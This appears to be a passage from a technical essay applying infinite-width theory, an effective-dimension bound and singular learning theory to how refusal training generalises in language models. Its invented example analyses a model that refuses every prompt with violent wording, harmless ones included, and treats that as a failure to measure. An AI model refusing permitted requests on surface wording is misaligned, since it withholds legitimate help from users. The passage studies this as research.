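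Hidden units keep learning in the maximal-update limit, a different infinite-width limit. Suppose an output adds up $h$ units and has to change by 1. The tangent kernel limit divides the sum by $\sqrt{h}$, so each unit needs to move by only $1/\sqrt{h}$. The maximal-update limit divides it by $h$, so each unit has to move by about 1, however wide the network is. The features therefore change during training, and pretraining can make two prompts' features more similar.

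This limit removes the main objection to infinite-width theory, but no fixed kernel formula gives the trained output, which is much harder to calculate. Yang and Hu's word-analogy experiment shows that networks in this limit can learn useful features, but doesn't test how refusals spread.

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, keep the gradients that define the tangent kernel but evaluate them after training. Let $G$ be the average outer product of these gradients over the training inputs, and let $H$ be the curvature matrix of the training loss, including a penalty on large weights. Their measure of complexity is

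$$d_{\text{eff}}=\operatorname{tr}\big[(H^{-1}G)^2\big],$$

which roughly counts the directions in which the predictions react to the training data. The expected gap between training and test error is at most of order $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}/n}$ for $n$ examples, under assumptions that include squared loss and a bounded training error. But the test inputs in the theorem are the training inputs with new noisy targets. The bound therefore does not cover unseen prompts.

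Singular learning theory concerns which of several solutions training prefers. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain its relevance to alignment. In Bayesian inference with $n$ examples, the solution with the lowest value of

$$n\,\ell+\lambda\log n$$

is the most probable, where $\ell$ is the average loss and $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. A simple solution can therefore win despite fitting the data less well.

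In an invented example, one solution refuses every prompt with violent wording, and another refuses only harmful requests. Suppose the wording rule has an average loss that is 0.02 higher but a learning coefficient, which measures complexity, that is 10 lower. With 2,000 examples, its poorer fit raises its free energy by 40 and its simplicity lowers it by 76, so the theory predicts the wording rule. The more accurate rule has the lower free energy only above about 4,200 examples. Unlike a fixed kernel, this theory allows the two solutions to have completely different internal features.

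The formula applies to Bayesian inference with large $n$, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable weights. Nobody appears to have tested the theory on refusal. Researchers could estimate the learning coefficient throughout refusal training and check whether the coefficient rises when the model begins to answer harmless prompts that look harmful while still refusing harmful ones.
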